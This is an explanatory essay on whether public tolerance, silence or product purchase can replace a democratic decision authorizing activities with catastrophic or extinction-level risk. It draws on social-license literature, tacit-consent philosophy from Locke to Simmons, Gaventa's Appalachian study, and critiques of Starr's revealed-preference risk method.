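# Can informal public acceptance replace democratic authorization of catastrophic-risk activities?

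## What are informal acceptance and democratic authorization?

Some activities carry a chance, perhaps a small one, of killing much or all of humanity. People disagree about what could give anyone the right to run such an activity. Some think public tolerance is enough, as long as people keep buying the products and don't protest. Others think only voters, or institutions that answer to them, can authorize it.

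A hypothetical firm's own engineers estimate that its process has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing a global catastrophe. Fifty million people buy the product, and a few dozen protest outside the head office. The firm has a company registration and building permits, but no legislature has ever voted on whether it may run the risk. An executive will cite the fifty million customers and the lack of wider protest as evidence that the public accepts the risk. A critic will reply that nobody asked the public. The customers are less than one percent of the roughly eight billion people alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them among people who aren't customers.

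The executive is appealing to informal acceptance, which is tolerance, use, purchase or absence of protest, with no binding public decision. The critic wants democratic authorization, which is a decision, by voters or by a body accountable to them, that an identified activity may proceed on stated terms. A poll showing 70 percent support does not meet this definition because it is not a decision. A general election is a decision, but voters did not decide about the firm's process if no party mentioned it. A minister who privately tells the firm to carry on has set no terms that anyone could check. A referendum on the process or a statute would qualify. A permit from a regulator that a legislature had set up to judge this kind of risk would plausibly qualify too.

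The firm's business is a catastrophic-risk activity because it could cause mass death far beyond the people who chose it. If it could end humanity, it carries an extinction-level risk, and nobody would be left afterward to correct the mistake or compensate for it. Either way, the firm engages in risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm that they did not choose.

### Two senses of legitimacy

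Both sides will call their position legitimate, but the word has two meanings. An activity or authority has descriptive legitimacy when people regard it as rightful, and normative legitimacy when it is rightful, whatever people believe. The descriptive sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that every system of authority rests on the belief of those who obey it, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its rulers, or because they trust its legality. Weber wanted to explain why some political orders are stable, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the believers are right.

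Philosophers who use the normative sense care whether the believers are right, and they disagree about what makes authority rightful. John Locke thought it required consent, express or tacit. He did not think consent was sufficient, since a government that suspended the natural law would be illegitimate whatever its subjects had agreed to. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought rightful authority depended on the democratic justification of the laws. Both wrote about states, not firms, but the executive's argument derives loosely from Locke's and the critic's from Rousseau's. The political theorist David Beetham, whose position is closer to Weber's, argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing in it is not enough. On that view, the firm would have to show that its process is compatible with what people already think about who may endanger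 whom.

An activity can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Abiri (2026) uses the sociological sense in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. The opposite case matters more here. If the imagined firm had hidden its engineers' estimate, the public might well regard the business as entirely proper, but that belief would not make it proper.

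### Where the social license comes from

Companies use the term "social license to operate" for the continuing acceptance of their activity by the people it affects, as distinct from their legal permits. *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019) repeats the usual story of the term's origin, which begins at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. James Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the mining company Placer Dome, argued there that a mine needed both a legal license from the government and an unwritten one that local communities could grant or withhold. He argued that a project without the unwritten license faced conflict, delay or worse.

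Breakey (2023) writes in *The Social Licence to Operate* that Cooney worked on managing risk for extraction companies in developing countries and had noticed that local people, sometimes with help from international campaigners, could disrupt a mine even if it complied with the law and had the central government's support. Hall, in *A state of licence*, cites an analysis of 50 mining projects in which one mine, with a capital cost of three to five billion dollars, stood to lose about 20 million dollars for every week of delay. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate*, an early text on the subject, attributed such conflicts more to local people's growing wish for some control over their future than to hostility toward mining.

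Cooney did not coin the phrase, however. In *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, Vanclay (2026) searched databases and newspaper archives and found several earlier uses, but did not find out who said it first. A Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996. A doctoral thesis on education, defended in November 1995, applies it in passing to colleges. Some scholars credit Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996, but Moore told Vanclay that he had not invented it. The most promising lead is an inquiry into the future of business that Britain's Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995. Its final report used "licence to operate" fourteen times, to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's conduct. Mark Goyder, who ran the inquiry, recalled hearing the idea in 1992 from a former managing director of BP, who said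 it was current in the extractive industries.

The correction moves the date back a few years but changes the purpose little. Most of the early users were managers worried about reputation, expansion and delay. Goyder also wrote in a 1993 paper that with good measures a business could more easily show what it was achieving "and thus avoid regulation."

That remark is something of an exception, because in mining the social license came on top of a legal one. According to Yates and Horvath (2013), a recognized authority grants a regulatory license at a specific time and with a defined scope, while a social license is informal and has no basis in law. They add that holding the regulatory license does not usually remove the need for the social one. The imagined firm, by contrast, has informal acceptance but no public decision about the risk.

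### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

Over the following decades the phrase took on a moral meaning. In *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney (2017) recalls that the idea began inside the mining industry as a way of handling political and social risk, and seems to find it ironic that opponents of mines now treat it as an inviolable principle. According to *Practitioner Summary IV*, a short guide to the concept, the moral version rests on the reasoning that the ethical question of whether an operation is acceptable depends on the descriptive question of whether key communities accept it.

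Moving from descriptive to normative legitimacy requires an argument, and Dare (2023) contends in *The Normativity of Social Licence* that nobody has supplied one. Some writers rely on an analogy with the licenses that institutions issue, and others build moral force into their definition of social licence. Neither approach establishes that acceptance confers a right to proceed. Dare allows that a community's approval may be one factor in whether a practice ought to go ahead, but holds that it cannot settle the question.

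Hall defends the social license by drawing on the social contract tradition. He is responding to Luke Malpass, who said that the social license does not exist and that a powerless public could neither grant nor withdraw it, because Parliament holds the real power. Hall replies that Parliament's power comes from citizens, who license the state to rule and can exercise the same sovereignty over companies through protest, consultation and what they choose to buy. He is right that a legislature gets its authority from the public, but it does not follow that a purchase carries the same authority as a vote. Every eligible citizen has an equal vote, while the imagined firm's fifty million customers are only the people who wanted its product.

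### Three criticisms of the social license

Even in mining, where the stakes are smaller, the idea of a social license has drawn heavy criticism. In *Social licence and mining*, Owen and Kemp (2013) examine *Breaking New Ground*, a landmark 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, and find that it depicts a distrusted industry threatened by opposition groups. They conclude that the industry uses the notion of a social license to respond to opposition and keep the sector viable. They grant that it raised the profile of social issues inside companies. But a company that wants less opposition can reduce either the harm or the complaints, and an outsider who sees only that opposition has fallen cannot tell which it did.

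Informal acceptance also raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Meesters, Wostyn and colleagues (2020), in *The Social Licence to Operate and the legitimacy of resource extraction*, reviewed recent research and found a bias toward people who live near the site, especially the vocal and well organized. Researchers seldom considered more distant people whom the operation also affected. Only two of the studies connected the social license to the severity and probability of impacts at different scales. Vanclay's archive includes an example of a company overlooking affected people. In 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, admitted that at the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea the company had dealt with most of the communities along the river but had not paid enough attention to the people who suffered the worst sedimentation. A global risk affects everyone, so acceptance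 near the site shows very little about whether the affected community accepts it. Meesters and colleagues want a broader test of legitimacy, in which an operation must also be justifiable and open to political deliberation well beyond the neighborhood.

The third criticism is that a social license is no proxy for accountability. Overduin and Moore (2017), in *Social license to operate*, concluded this from a study of a valley in British Columbia where coal mining has contaminated the water. An earlier version of the work, Overduin (2015), *Exploring the role for private actors in water governance*, reports that one company ran five mountaintop mines in the Elk Valley and that selenium in the river had passed the level that is safe for aquatic life. In 23 interviews, many people nonetheless spoke warmly of the company. It answered questions quickly and paid for community projects, and one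 participant had more faith in it than in the provincial government. Its money also helped a local group monitor the water.

Yet nobody could say how to measure the license, and interviewees disagreed about who enforced it. An adviser to the local Indigenous Nation complained that the company was buying its license by funding the environmental groups that should have been monitoring it. Meanwhile, the mines kept expanding. This is one valley and a small sample, but one case is enough to show that goodwill toward a company can coexist with serious harm from its operations.

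Supporters of industry also object to social license. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) calls it a threat to the rule of law because its adherents treat the outcome of a properly authorized legal process as invalid until the project also wins social approval. When Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in August 2026 that AI data centers must earn a social license, The Spectator Australia's *Licence to kill (businesses)* (2026) replied that nobody had ever issued one. The columnist and the researchers in the Elk Valley have little else in common, but both point out that no identifiable body grants the license or can revoke it.

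### Consent, evidence and provisional permission

People who appeal to acceptance may be making different claims. The strongest is that acceptance counts as consent, so people who accept a risk give up a complaint they would otherwise have had. Morrison (2014), in *Do politicians need a social licence?*, lists consent among the elements of a social license. Overduin distinguishes consent from a social license. The free, prior and informed consent recognized in international law includes a right to refuse. People need information, time and resources to exercise that right, and a social license requires none of these. Silence can amount to tacit consent only where people understand it as agreement. A customer who accepts a danger also accepts it only for themselves.

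A more modest claim is that acceptance is evidence of what people want. This evidence informs whoever has to decide, who may find that other considerations outweigh it, but it doesn't transfer any right to the firm. Taebi argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that governing risky technology requires analyzing both, since a focus on acceptance alone can miss ethical problems, particularly where the risks cross borders or fall on later generations.

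The quality of the evidence also varies. Vanclay holds that open protest shows a community has not granted a social license, but that the absence of protest does not show it has. Protest takes effort, so it usually means that someone objects, whereas people keep quiet for many reasons. In the Elk Valley, a biologist attributed the company's high standing to the number of residents who worked for it or supplied it. If people who have never heard of a risk are as quiet as people who have weighed it and approve, an observer cannot tell from their silence which group is larger.

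Acceptance might also ground provisional permission to proceed, which the public can withdraw. This is closest to how the literature describes social license. Manaaki Whenua - Landcare Research's *Methodological and analytical approaches to gauge social licence to operate* defines it as ongoing approval that "may be revoked at any stage," and Morrison adds that a company cannot award it to itself. The idea is appealing for a new activity with uncertain effects, since nobody has to approve the activity forever. But the public must be able to learn that things are going wrong and stop the activity while stopping it still helps. Neighbors can blockade a mine, but with an extinction-level risk the public would have to withdraw permission before the accident, based on warning signs.

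The answer may well differ for each claim. The imagined firm's sales are decent evidence that people like the product, but poor evidence of what they think about the risk. They do not amount to consent from the billions of people who bought nothing. Whether the sales could support provisional permission depends on whether anyone outside the firm could shut the process down in time.

It also matters whether acceptance is supposed to replace authorization, or only to precede or supplement it. At Cooney's mines, acceptance was meant to supplement authorization, since the government had already issued permits. Breakey describes a proposal by Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin in which acceptance would precede authorization of lethal autonomous weapons, which existing law leaves partly unregulated. Civil society groups would identify which weapons have a social license and which do not, to press states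 to legislate. Ghori and Yasin still think law will eventually be necessary. The executive of the imagined firm needs the much stronger claim that enough acceptance makes a public decision unnecessary.

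## When does silence count as consent?

The executive's boldest claim was that acceptance amounts to consent. Most people whom the imagined firm's process endangers have neither bought the product nor said anything about it, so for them the claim has to rest on silence. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about what silence can authorize, usually because they wanted to know why people should obey a government they never agreed to obey.

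### Locke's traveler and Hume's passenger

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that nobody comes under political power without their own consent. Few people swear an oath to their government, so he needed a more common act that could count as consent. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to obey its laws, and that simply being within the territory is enough.

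Even for Locke, this consent is limited. The obligation begins and ends with the enjoyment, so a landowner who sells up may leave and join another country. Becoming a member of the society takes an express promise, not just living quietly under its laws. The traveler consents to the law, so if a legislature had passed a statute on the firm's process, Locke's argument might oblige residents to respect it. But people who agree to obey the law don't agree to everything that others may lawfully do. A tenant who accepts the city's bylaws can still complain when a neighbor fills the cellar with explosives that the bylaws overlooked. In the same way, residents haven't agreed to the firm's process just because the law doesn't forbid it, as the executive might argue.

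In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued against treating residence as consent. He said people can tacitly consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and people born under an established government think they owe it allegiance from birth. Many of them also can't leave. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while he slept. The man can leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning, so his staying aboard doesn't show that he freely consents to the captain's rule.

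Hume also imagined a usurper who drives out the lawful royal family and keeps his troops so disciplined that nobody even murmurs against him for ten or twelve years. His subjects hate him but live as quietly as they would under a king they loved, so an observer could not tell the two reigns apart from their quietness alone.

Hume still called consent the best foundation of government where it exists. He thought the nearest thing to real tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose ruler and laws he already knew. That foreigner could have lived elsewhere, but people under an extinction-level risk have nowhere else to live, and most of them don't know the terms they are living under. For people other than such settlers, Hume based the duty to obey on need, since society could not survive without government. The executive could similarly argue that society needs the firm's product,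 but that would be an argument about benefits, in which the public's silence plays no part.

Class notes from Pomona College raise an awkward case for Hume. An army that surrenders to escape annihilation seems to make a valid agreement, although its only alternative was death, and Thomas Hobbes modeled his social contract on agreements of roughly this kind. Perhaps, then, consent does not always require a tolerable alternative. But the army's commander declares the surrender, and the soldiers lay down their arms in return for their lives. Hume's passenger has only slept, and nobody has offered him anything. The example may show that some agreements made under pressure are valid, but it does not show that inaction can count as an agreement.

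### The boardroom

There are better examples of tacit consent than residence. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the standard one in a 1976 article, which he reworked as a chapter of *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). At the end of a company's board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have now given the chairman a new right to move the meeting and have taken on a duty to attend. Their silence binds them as firmly as saying yes would have, since "tacit" describes only how they expressed their consent.

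Ordinary silence does not work this way, and Simmons sets out five conditions that separate the two:

1. The person knows that the situation calls for their consent.
2. There is a definite period of reasonable length for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The end of that period is clear.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

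The first three conditions guard against misunderstanding. If one of them fails, a silent person may have missed what was happening, not known the procedure, or thought there was still time. The fourth would fail if board tradition required objectors to perform a perfect back handspring. The fifth would fail if Jones were also the local magistrate and imprisoned anyone who disagreed with him. Simmons's conditions aren't unreasonably strict, though. A member who keeps quiet out of nervousness, or for fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

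Simmons admits that the fifth condition is disputable, because one could describe silence out of fear as real consent that isn't binding. Either way, Jones gets no right to move the meeting.

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling each new adult that he may leave with his property, and that if he stays he has agreed to obey. Simmons grants that a formal offer like this could satisfy the first three conditions of the test, but he doubts that it could satisfy the last two. People cannot take their home, family and friends with them, and losing these would be at least a small disaster for most. A government could offer to pay its poorest citizens' moving costs, but this would not help people who wanted to decline a global risk, because they would face it wherever they moved.

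Simmons also distinguishes consent from approval. He uses "consent" for an act by which someone gives another person a right to do something that normally only the giver is free to do, whereas approval is an attitude. A board member who is away on holiday may think Tuesday is an excellent idea without having consented to it, while a member who loathes the idea consents by staying quiet when Jones asks. Even if the executive could prove that most people feel warmly toward the firm, this would establish only approval, and it would leave open whether anyone can give such a right on behalf of the rest of humanity.

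It is also not enough that people would have agreed if asked. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons allows one version of this argument, for treating an unconscious accident victim who would have consented if able. That treatment is justified partly because the victim cannot answer. This is not true of most of the public, and a firm that is sure people would agree has little reason not to ask them.

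### Does consent have to be intentional?

Simmons calls Locke's suggestion that people can give binding consent unintentionally "a patent absurdity." He thinks consent resembles a promise in this respect. Someone who can show that they had no idea they were taking on an obligation has shown that they never promised. He also argues that consent theories are attractive because they protect people from acquiring obligations to a government unknowingly or against their will. That protection would disappear if officials could read consent into people's conduct regardless of what those people intended.

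The legal philosopher Joseph Raz requires slightly less than Simmons: a person must be aware of what her act does, but need not intend it. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a set of online notes, quotes Raz's 1986 definition. It holds that a person consents by doing or omitting something in the belief that this will change another's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. In Raz's example, a park has a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor who has read the notice consents by walking in, even if her only purpose is to enjoy the park.

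The difference hardly matters in the imagined firm's case, because people who have never heard of its process have neither the intention nor the belief. Even those who have heard of it are unlikely to think that going to work as usual gives the firm a right to endanger them.

In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward rejects both requirements. He changes the boardroom example so that one member is daydreaming when Jones clearly makes his announcement and asks for objections. The daydreamer hears none of it and says nothing. When he later learns about the Tuesday meeting, his colleagues could naturally tell him that he consented by not objecting. Edward concludes that consent does not require intention. To protect people from being held to consent they never gave, he would ask whether they were responsible for the sign of consent. The daydreamer was responsible for his silence because he could have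 listened. Edward adds that people might agree to such a rule in advance. Joining a board, for example, could include accepting that silence after a clear call for objections counts as consent, whatever the silent member was thinking about.

This seems right about boards. Simmons later conceded something close to it. He allowed that a diner who orders a meal without realizing that he will have to pay still owes the money if he should have known.

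The point less clearly helps someone who relies on public silence. The daydreamer had joined the board and was in the room when Jones spoke, whereas the public has joined no body with a rule about silence, and nobody has called for objections. Someone who ignored years of headlines about the firm may be to blame for not knowing about the risk, but none of those headlines included a warning that silence would count as permission. Edward also allows that unintentional consent might bind people in some matters without ever creating a duty to obey a government. If that duty is too serious to acquire by daydreaming, a risk of death is probably too serious to accept that way.

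### Presumed consent and willing residents

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, applies ordinary legal reasoning to Locke and arrives at a more modest theory, in which tacit consent is a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. Courts often use such presumptions. For example, a judge may presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived until somebody shows that it didn't.

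This reply to Simmons would be the most useful one for the executive, because silence would count as agreement until a critic produced evidence against it. But that presumption is reasonable only where silent people usually do agree, just as the judge's presumption is reasonable only where the mail usually arrives. The executive would first have to show that silent people usually agree. A single good survey might then rebut the presumption, if most respondents had never heard of the risk.

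Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, goes further and defends Locke's conclusion. He argues that people can consent without intending to. He once read a sign outside a port terminal in Barbados under which anyone who entered gave valid consent to screening or inspection, and he walked in. He was trying to reach the streets of Bridgetown and never aimed to consent, but he thinks he plainly did. On his view, inaction can also count as unintended consent. In his example, a host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning. One guest hears this, gets absorbed in a conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear thinks the guest owes the money despite having meant to leave earlier.

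Puryear's knowledge condition requires only that people could reasonably be expected to know what their conduct means. Educated adults understand that they submit to another country's laws by entering it, and he thinks they can easily infer that they submit to their own country's laws by staying. To answer Hume, he borrows Locke's story of a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. The man cannot leave, but he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most residents of liberal democracies also stay willingly, and he guesses that fewer than ten percent of people in the United States would rather live elsewhere.

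Even if all of this is correct, the executive cannot extend it to the whole planet. The executive might argue that although people cannot leave the Earth, nearly all of them are glad to be here, and those who follow the news know what the firm is doing. But in Puryear's examples, somebody with authority over a place attaches a condition to being there. The port authorities control the terminal, and the host owns the house. The firm has no such authority over the Earth, so it cannot make staying alive a sign of agreement. If it could, its opponents could equally announce that everyone who stays alive has refused.

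Puryear's theory, like Locke's, concerns consent to the lawful actions of a state. If it succeeds, it strengthens a legislature's claim to decide on the firm's process, which is closer to what the critic wanted than what the executive wanted.

### The five conditions applied

The executive could still argue that public silence passes Simmons's test. Suppose a mining company describes its plans at a public meeting in a nearby village, where many households expect to depend on the mine for work. The table compares the village with the boardroom and with a world population facing an extinction-level risk that a firm has disclosed but never put to a public decision.

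| Condition | Boardroom | Village beside a proposed mine | World population facing an extinction-level risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is being asked for | Yes | Partly: people know about the mine, but perhaps not that silence will count as a yes | No: many have never heard of the risk, and nobody has asked them |
| Set period for objections | Yes, when Jones asks | Only if the company or a regulator opens one | No |
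| Clear end to the period | Yes, when the meeting closes | Only if someone announces a deadline | No |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes | Usually, for people who can attend and speak the language of the meeting | Partly: many can complain freely, but no office collects objections |
| Objecting is not very costly | Yes | Doubtful for anyone who needs work at the mine | Varies: safe in some countries, dangerous in others |

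The world population's silence meets none of Simmons's first three conditions. The executive has a better case on the last two than critics might expect. Writing to a newspaper is easy in a free country, and Hume's drowning passenger is not a fair comparison for someone who can complain safely. Complaining does not let anyone escape the risk, but the fifth condition concerns what happens to people because they object, and the firm does nothing to them for objecting.

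A conscientious company could meet most of the conditions for consent that were missing in the village. It could tell people that it wants their consent, explain how to object, set a deadline and promise in writing not to hold objections against job applicants. Continued silence would then be some evidence of consent. But people can withdraw a social license at any stage, so there is no point at which their silence becomes consent, and the license cannot amount to tacit consent on Simmons's account.

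Even with better notices and deadlines, the whole world's silence could not count as consent. Simmons's encyclopedia entry lists competence among the requirements of binding consent, and the world's population includes infants and people too ill to understand the question.

### Why people stay silent without agreeing

Even when silence does not amount to consent, it may be evidence of what people think. The strength of that evidence depends on how many opponents would object publicly.

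If eight people protest against a factory in a town of 1,000 adults, they could be one in five of 40 objectors or one in fifty of 400. A manager who only counts protesters cannot tell whether 4% or 40% of the town objects without knowing why the other objectors stayed at home.

Some residents don't object because they have never heard of the danger. Others know about it and dislike it but are resigned, because they can see that one more letter is unlikely to change the outcome and they have other things to do. Fear can also keep people silent, even those close to power. Hume observed that the men who carry out a usurpation may wish for the usurper's fall and still obey him, because none of them knows what the others are thinking.

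The best-known study of silence among people with a serious grievance is *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982). Gaventa set out to explain why people in Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, put up with poverty, unemployment and dangerous work beside enormous coal wealth. A British company, the American Association, had dominated the valley for decades. *In Appalachia*, an early-1970s article in Southern Exposure, reported that the company owned about 85 percent of the valley's land, some 50,000 acres. In one county it held 17 percent of the surface and perhaps 90 percent of the coal but provided only 3 percent of local revenue.

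The article is openly hostile to the company, but the incidents it describes show what objectors faced. Coal-mining jobs in the county fell from 1,230 in 1952 to 282 in 1958. Lewis Lowe, who had worked in the mines for 46 years, lost his home to the company twice. Once, it gave him, his wife and their six children three days to leave in the middle of winter. The company also refused to consider a community group's request for half an acre for a health clinic. Citizens organized to demand that the county enforce its tax laws, but very little changed. A resident who watched that campaign fail could reasonably decide not to join the next one.

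Gaventa explained the quiet by how power had built up over time. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2018), his look back at the study, traces the quiet to corporate control of land and minerals, which let some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. He argued that power in its extreme form could lead people to accept and even defend an unjust state of affairs. A reviewer of the original book drew the lesson that power involves preventing decisions as much as making them. If a demand never reaches the agenda, no vote is held on it and often no one protests.

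The claim that people had come to accept their own subjection needs care. If a scholar may attribute any contentment to power, no amount of agreement could ever count in a company's favor, and the theory could never be proved wrong. The political scientist James Scott made nearly the opposite criticism, that Gaventa had concentrated on quiescence and might have missed resistance that residents hid from outsiders. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. If residents were resisting where researchers and company managers could not see them, the managers had even less reason to take their silence for approval.

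Later events give some support to both men. Over the following decades, two large organizing groups grew out of small groups in communities that mining interests had tightly controlled, and they fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. According to Gaventa, both emerged from activists' research into who owned the land. Once some residents had the facts and an organization, they objected to arrangements that had met little visible opposition before. This shows that years of quiet can come before strong opposition, though it doesn't prove that all their neighbors felt the same way, and one valley cannot show how common this kind of silence is. The quiet lasted even though the people of Clear Fork Valley could see the strip mines from their porches, whereas a one-in-ten-thousand annual chance of catastrophe gives people nothing to see until the catastrophe happens.

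### Would an open debate repair the argument?

Suppose the imagined firm's estimate has been front-page news for two years. Experts have argued about it on television, and polls show that most adults understand it. Everyone can speak safely, yet hardly anyone protests.

This silence would be much better evidence than the silence in Gaventa's valley. The debate would have removed most of the ignorance and, at least in free countries, most of the fear. People would also have learned what their neighbors think, which the usurper's men in Hume's essay never could. An official deciding whether to permit the process could fairly conclude that many people tolerate the risk, or at least don't object strongly enough to protest, and should give that some weight.

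Public silence after two years of front-page argument would still not be tacit consent on Simmons's test, because nobody has said when the debate closes or that silence at the end will count as a yes. People who have silently agreed cannot be told apart from people who are still undecided, or who reasonably expect their elected representatives to settle the matter. A better public debate makes it more natural to keep quiet while waiting for that decision.

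A free debate will also include people who argue against the process. Even if they never join a protest, they have objected in public, and one audible "I object" would have been enough to break the silence in Jones's boardroom. Someone then has to decide how much their objections count. Locke held that the majority decides, because unanimous consent is "next to impossible ever to be had." He thought a majority could bind the rest only because they had all first agreed to form one political community. Without such a community, the objectors have no duty to give way, and even with one, someone has to count the people on each side.

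A government that wanted to fill these gaps could send every adult a letter that describes the risk, includes an objection form, and states the deadline and the number of objections that would stop the process. This would closely resemble a referendum, except that the government would count people who never read the letter as voting yes.

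## Does using a technology authorize its risks?

The executive of the imagined firm has better evidence of public acceptance than silence, because fifty million people voluntarily pay for the product. Economists often trust this kind of evidence more than opinion polls. They use the term "revealed preference" for what people seem to want, judging by what they do or buy. If behavior also reveals how much danger people will accept, a regulator could find the acceptable level of risk in accident statistics, and a vote might seem unnecessary.

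### Starr's method

Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find the level of risk people accept in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). He argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost "empirically by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps." If a technology killed too many people for the good it did, people would give it up or someone would make it safer. The death rates that remained after decades of such corrections would show what people accept.

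The method depends on two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from Starr before testing his results. The first is that national accident records show consistent patterns in deaths caused by technology. The second is that the preferences people revealed in the past last long enough to predict what they will accept later.

Starr graphed each activity's risk of death per hour of exposure against its average yearly benefit in dollars per person involved. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he estimated the benefit from what people spent on them. For those they can't easily avoid, such as living with electric power, he estimated it from how much the activity added to their income. He also compared miners' wages with their accident rates.

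He concluded from these data that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity that brings twice the benefit. He also estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and suggested that people judge other dangers by comparing them with the risk of dying from disease.

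Starr meant these results to guide decisions about new technology. He estimated that conventional electricity was associated with about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and he used that figure as a standard for judging nuclear plants.

The factor of 1,000 counts against the executive's argument. If Starr was right, the risk that fifty million customers willingly accept is far higher than the other 7.95 billion people would tolerate for the same benefit, and most of those people get less benefit or none. Even a method that infers acceptance from behavior would require the firm to meet a much stricter standard for people who didn't choose the product.

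Starr also applied his reasoning to the Vietnam War. Assuming that the country expected some long-run benefit from the war, he found that the risk to society as a whole was not very different from the average risk of death from disease. But many of the soldiers were conscripts, so their death rate reflects the risk the government was prepared to impose on them and is little evidence of what they would have accepted. Starr partly recognized this problem, warning that authorities or dogma could influence public acceptance of involuntary risks.

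### What became of the numbers

Otway and Cohen worked in Austria on a research project about how societies respond to technological risk. They worried that others were treating Starr's formulas almost as laws of human behavior, so they re-examined his data.

Otway and Cohen began with Starr's figures for miners. Starr had compared accident rates with total wages, but a miner who faced no danger would still earn something. When they subtracted this basic pay, which they estimated at about $2.00 an hour in 1967, Starr's cubic relationship became close to a straight line, on which twice the extra pay went with twice the risk. They also noticed that large coal mines generally paid more than small ones, although the small mines had more accidents, so danger could not be the only thing that determined wages. Two other researchers had added figures from other kinds of mining and other American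 states, and concluded that the data did not justify inferring any relationship.

Otway and Cohen then fitted new curves to Starr's data points for other activities. Risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit therefore multiplies the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also cross, so the gap between them has no fixed size, and Otway and Cohen thought any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk "would seem speculative."

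The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary, and excluding it leaves three. Even the choice of those three is debatable, because many people would call flying voluntary, and moving aviation to the voluntary curve would change both curves.

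The benefit figures were no more reliable. Starr had valued electric power at about $1,000 a year for each American, based on how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They didn't claim either figure was right, but under Starr's cubic relation, a benefit ten times smaller justifies only a thousandth of the risk. Choosing between two defensible estimates would therefore change the justified risk by as much as the difference Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risk.

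Starr had added his own caveats and had not emphasized the formulas much. The executive could also drop the exponents and keep the simpler idea that people tolerate more danger when they get more in return. Otway and Cohen accepted that some such relationship exists.

The more serious problem is inferring people's preferences from accident rates. People act on how dangerous they think an activity is, which may differ from how dangerous the records show it was. They also act for reasons other than risk. Starr had noted that more Americans took up driving as cars became safer, until nearly everyone drove, and he thought the resulting level of risk probably reflected a true social judgment. Otway and Cohen replied that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have driven more because they could afford cars.

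In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues classed Starr's method as a form of bootstrapping, their term for methods that base future standards on the past. They objected that the method assumes past arrangements were good. People may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or had no better option. If the poor have always lived beside the factories, standards based on past statistics will perpetuate that unfairness. Markets are also slow to respond to harms that take decades to appear, such as some cancers.

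Many new technologies don't even have a track record to consult. Fischhoff (2015) notes in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* that people must often infer the effects of innovations such as synthetic biology and geoengineering long before anyone experiences them. Starr's process of trial, error and correction works for cars because people survive most of the errors and can learn from them. People facing an extinction-level risk would see a clean accident record until the extinction happened, whether its yearly chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

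### Asking people what they would accept

Researchers can also ask people directly. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey designed as an alternative to Starr's method. They asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, skiing, surgery, handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power.

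Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who later repeated the survey, describe how it worked in *What makes risk acceptable?* Some participants judged only the risk of dying from each item, and others judged only its benefits to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Then everyone decided whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave a level of acceptable risk. Finally, participants rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, new and dreaded it was, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

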